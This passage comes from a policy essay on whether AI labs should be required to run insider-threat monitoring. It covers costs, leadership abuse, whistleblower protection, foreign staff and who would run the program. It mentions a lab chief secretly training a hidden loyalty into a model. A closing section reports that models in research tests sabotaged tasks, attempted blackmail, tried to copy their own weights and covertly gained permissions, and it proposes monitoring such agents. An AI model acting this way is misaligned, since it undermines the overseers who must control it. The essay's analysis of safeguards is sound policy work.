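The lab would lose $20 million a year by paying for the monitoring, although society would gain far more than the monitoring cost. Labs have their own reasons to improve security. Investors may punish a company that loses its main asset, and OpenAI moved engineers to security work before anyone found the recorder. But a lab's incentive depends on how much it would lose itself, and others would bear most of the harm from, say, a foreign military using its stolen model.

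The argument for monitoring is weakest in its claim that monitoring would work well enough. The later leak cases are much better evidence for access limits and good logging at labs than for recording everyone's keystrokes.

Labs have one advantage over agencies, which is that the most valuable thing they hold is easy to identify. An intelligence agency has millions of documents that a spy might want, whereas a lab can concentrate on the weights of a few models and the code that trains them. Suppose 300 of a lab's 4,000 employees can reach the weights. At the false alarm rate used earlier, 0.1 percent of people per working day, analysts would face

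300 × 0.001 × 250 = 75 false alerts a year

compared with 1,000 if the lab monitored everyone. The real saving would be smaller, because people who handle weights move large files as part of their jobs. It would still be few enough alerts for someone to investigate each one properly. Ideas are harder to guard. A researcher can carry an important training method out of the building in her head, and no monitoring software would record it.

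The argument therefore supports a narrower requirement than its conclusion does. That requirement would cover the people who can copy or change the most capable models and would begin with logs and access limits.

### Objections and replies

Monitoring on classified networks is designed to protect secrets, not to catch leaders who misuse a capability. Suppose a lab's chief executive told two trusted engineers to train a hidden loyalty into a model, so that it would favor him once the government or other companies were using it. No secrets would leave the lab, and the engineers would be using their authorized accounts for work their boss had assigned, so a trigger for unauthorized activity would not go off.

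Monitoring could still help in such a case if someone outside the chief executive's control read the records. A log of every change to the training code would show what the engineers had done. A version of the two-person rule that NSA adopted after Snowden could require approval from someone who did not report to the people requesting the change. Both measures require treating management as a possible threat, which insider threat programs for contractors barely do.

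Under the contractor rule, the senior management official appoints the head of the insider threat program. A program head who investigated that official would be risking her career. A law could have her report to independent directors and require the lab to tell a regulator if it removed her. That would protect her at a company with a strong board, but less so where a founder controls the votes that elect the directors.

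If the government can see staff records, officials gain leverage over the lab. An administration in a dispute with a company could open a security review, demand a critic's messages or interview her colleagues. This worry is realistic because a court found that the government retaliated against Anthropic. Foreign employees would be especially vulnerable, because the government also decides whether they can stay in the country.

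Supporters of extending monitoring could propose limits in response. The lab would keep the records, and officials would need a specific incident and a judge's approval to see a named person's file. The law could also bar agencies from using the records in contract disputes. These limits would make casual pressure harder, but the executive branch would still have to enforce most of them against itself. The risk of such pressure is a strong reason not to require labs to provide a continuous feed of employee data.

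Monitoring could also expose employees who warn the public about unsafe models. The protections for cleared intelligence workers mostly do not apply to lab employees. A 2025 California law protects some employees of advanced AI developers who report catastrophic risks. Federal trade secret law also protects people who confidentially report a suspected violation of law to a government official or a lawyer, but it may not help when a lab creates a serious danger without breaking any law.

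As on classified networks, a whistleblower's activity records could look much like a thief's. There is some reason to worry that a lab's security office might define threats too broadly. Boguslaw reported in The American Prospect that an Anthropic job advertisement listed "activism" with terrorism and crime among the things an intelligence specialist would track. The company has told The Wall Street Journal that it follows concerning behavior through a "person-of-interest process". Those efforts target outsiders, and some respond to apparent threats of violence, so they are not evidence that Anthropic watches internal critics.

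Unlike intelligence workers, lab employees can usually report concerns to a regulator from a personal phone, because the concerns are not classified. The lab's software cannot capture those messages. A rule requiring monitoring could protect this option by forbidding labs to monitor personal devices and by naming an official to receive reports. Employees might still need to open company files to support their claims, and the lab would have a record of that. The November framework cites whistleblowers as a source of warnings about AI companies, so if monitoring frightened employees into silence, Congress would lose one of the sources of information behind the proposal.

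Many AI lab researchers are foreign nationals, and a requirement modeled on clearances would exclude most of them because clearances generally go only to US citizens. Labs could lose some of their best people, who might then work for competitors abroad. Khawam and Schnabel argue in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) that risk-based vetting would let labs keep recruiting foreign researchers while protecting national security. Monitoring is easier to separate from citizenship than clearances are, because a lab can log who copied a file regardless of that person's nationality.

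The Alfozan case will probably strengthen calls to restrict foreign staff, and foreign governments can put pressure on employees whose relatives live under their control. But Manning, Snowden and Teixeira were all Americans who had passed the government's vetting, so a lab could restrict its foreign staff completely and still have an insider problem. These three cases do not prove that foreign employees pose no extra risk, because almost everyone with a clearance is a citizen and there are few cleared foreigners to compare them with.

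### Who would run the monitoring

A law could leave the program with the company, give it to the government or have an independent examiner check it. The choice affects which people the monitoring can catch and who might abuse it.

| | Company-run program | Government-run program | Independent examiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the records | The lab | A federal agency | The lab, with samples open to the examiner |
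| What it does best | Spots unusual conduct, because it knows what each job requires | Links an employee to foreign intelligence | Finds weak safeguards and false reports from management |
| Whom it may miss | The lab's own leaders | Thieves whose work officials do not understand | Individual thieves between inspections |
| Likeliest abuse | Retaliation against critics | Political pressure on the lab | A friendly relationship with the lab |

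A lab has a large advantage in monitoring its own staff because it knows what their jobs require. A federal analyst would have trouble telling a researcher's normal transfer of training data from theft, just as NSA would have had trouble telling Snowden's normal work as an administrator from theft. But the FBI may know that a stranger cultivating a researcher works for a foreign intelligence service, which the lab could not discover alone. The government can warn the lab without access to its monitoring data.

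Companies that run their own programs tend to report favorably on them. The NSA told Congress it had completed safeguards that auditors later found unfinished, and a lab preparing to sell shares would have a stronger motive to do the same. An examiner could test a lab's program with staged thefts, without reading anyone's private messages.

This is practical because there are few labs. DCSA has about one industrial security employee for every 26 cleared facilities, whereas putting ten examiners in each of ten labs would take only 100 people. The examiners would have to understand how companies train AI models, though, and the labs pay people with that knowledge very well. Examiners who spend years inside one company may also start to think like its managers. Rotating them between labs would reduce this problem, but some expertise would be lost.

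The examiners in the November framework would be federal employees, so their independence would depend on who could fire them. If the President could remove them at will, labs and their staff would have some of the same fears as under a government-run program. The proposal sensibly confines the examiners to national security and keeps them out of business decisions and content moderation, but this does not protect them from political pressure.

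The best approach is probably for each company to run a program covering the people with access to its most capable models, and for an examiner to test that program and receive reports about executives. Investigators could get a named employee's records when they had evidence of a particular offense. An examiner with access to the models could also check them for signs of tampering by a lab's leaders, which monitoring ordinary employees would be unlikely to reveal.

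### AI agents as insiders

AI agents can also have authorized access to a lab's or agency's files, and Pistillo and colleagues propose treating them as insiders. They reason that an insider threat requires only authorized access and an action that causes harm, whether or not anyone intends it. In research settings, models have sabotaged tasks, attempted blackmail, tried to copy their own weights and covertly gained extra permissions. Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge that such tests do not establish how a model will behave in ordinary use. They recommend testing models under hostile conditions in the setting where they will work, monitoring them continuously and having procedures to cut off their access. Monitoring agents would be easier than monitoring people in some ways, because an organization can record all of an agent's inputs and outputs without most of the privacy objections. Other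 parts of an insider threat program have no obvious equivalent, since an agent has no debts or travel records to check, and a warning about prosecution may not deter it. The proposal addresses government agencies and contractors, but the argument applies just as well to agents that work on unreleased models inside a lab. If a lab monitored its researchers but not the agents they direct, those agents could still be used to copy or alter a model, and rules about "personnel" would not cover them.
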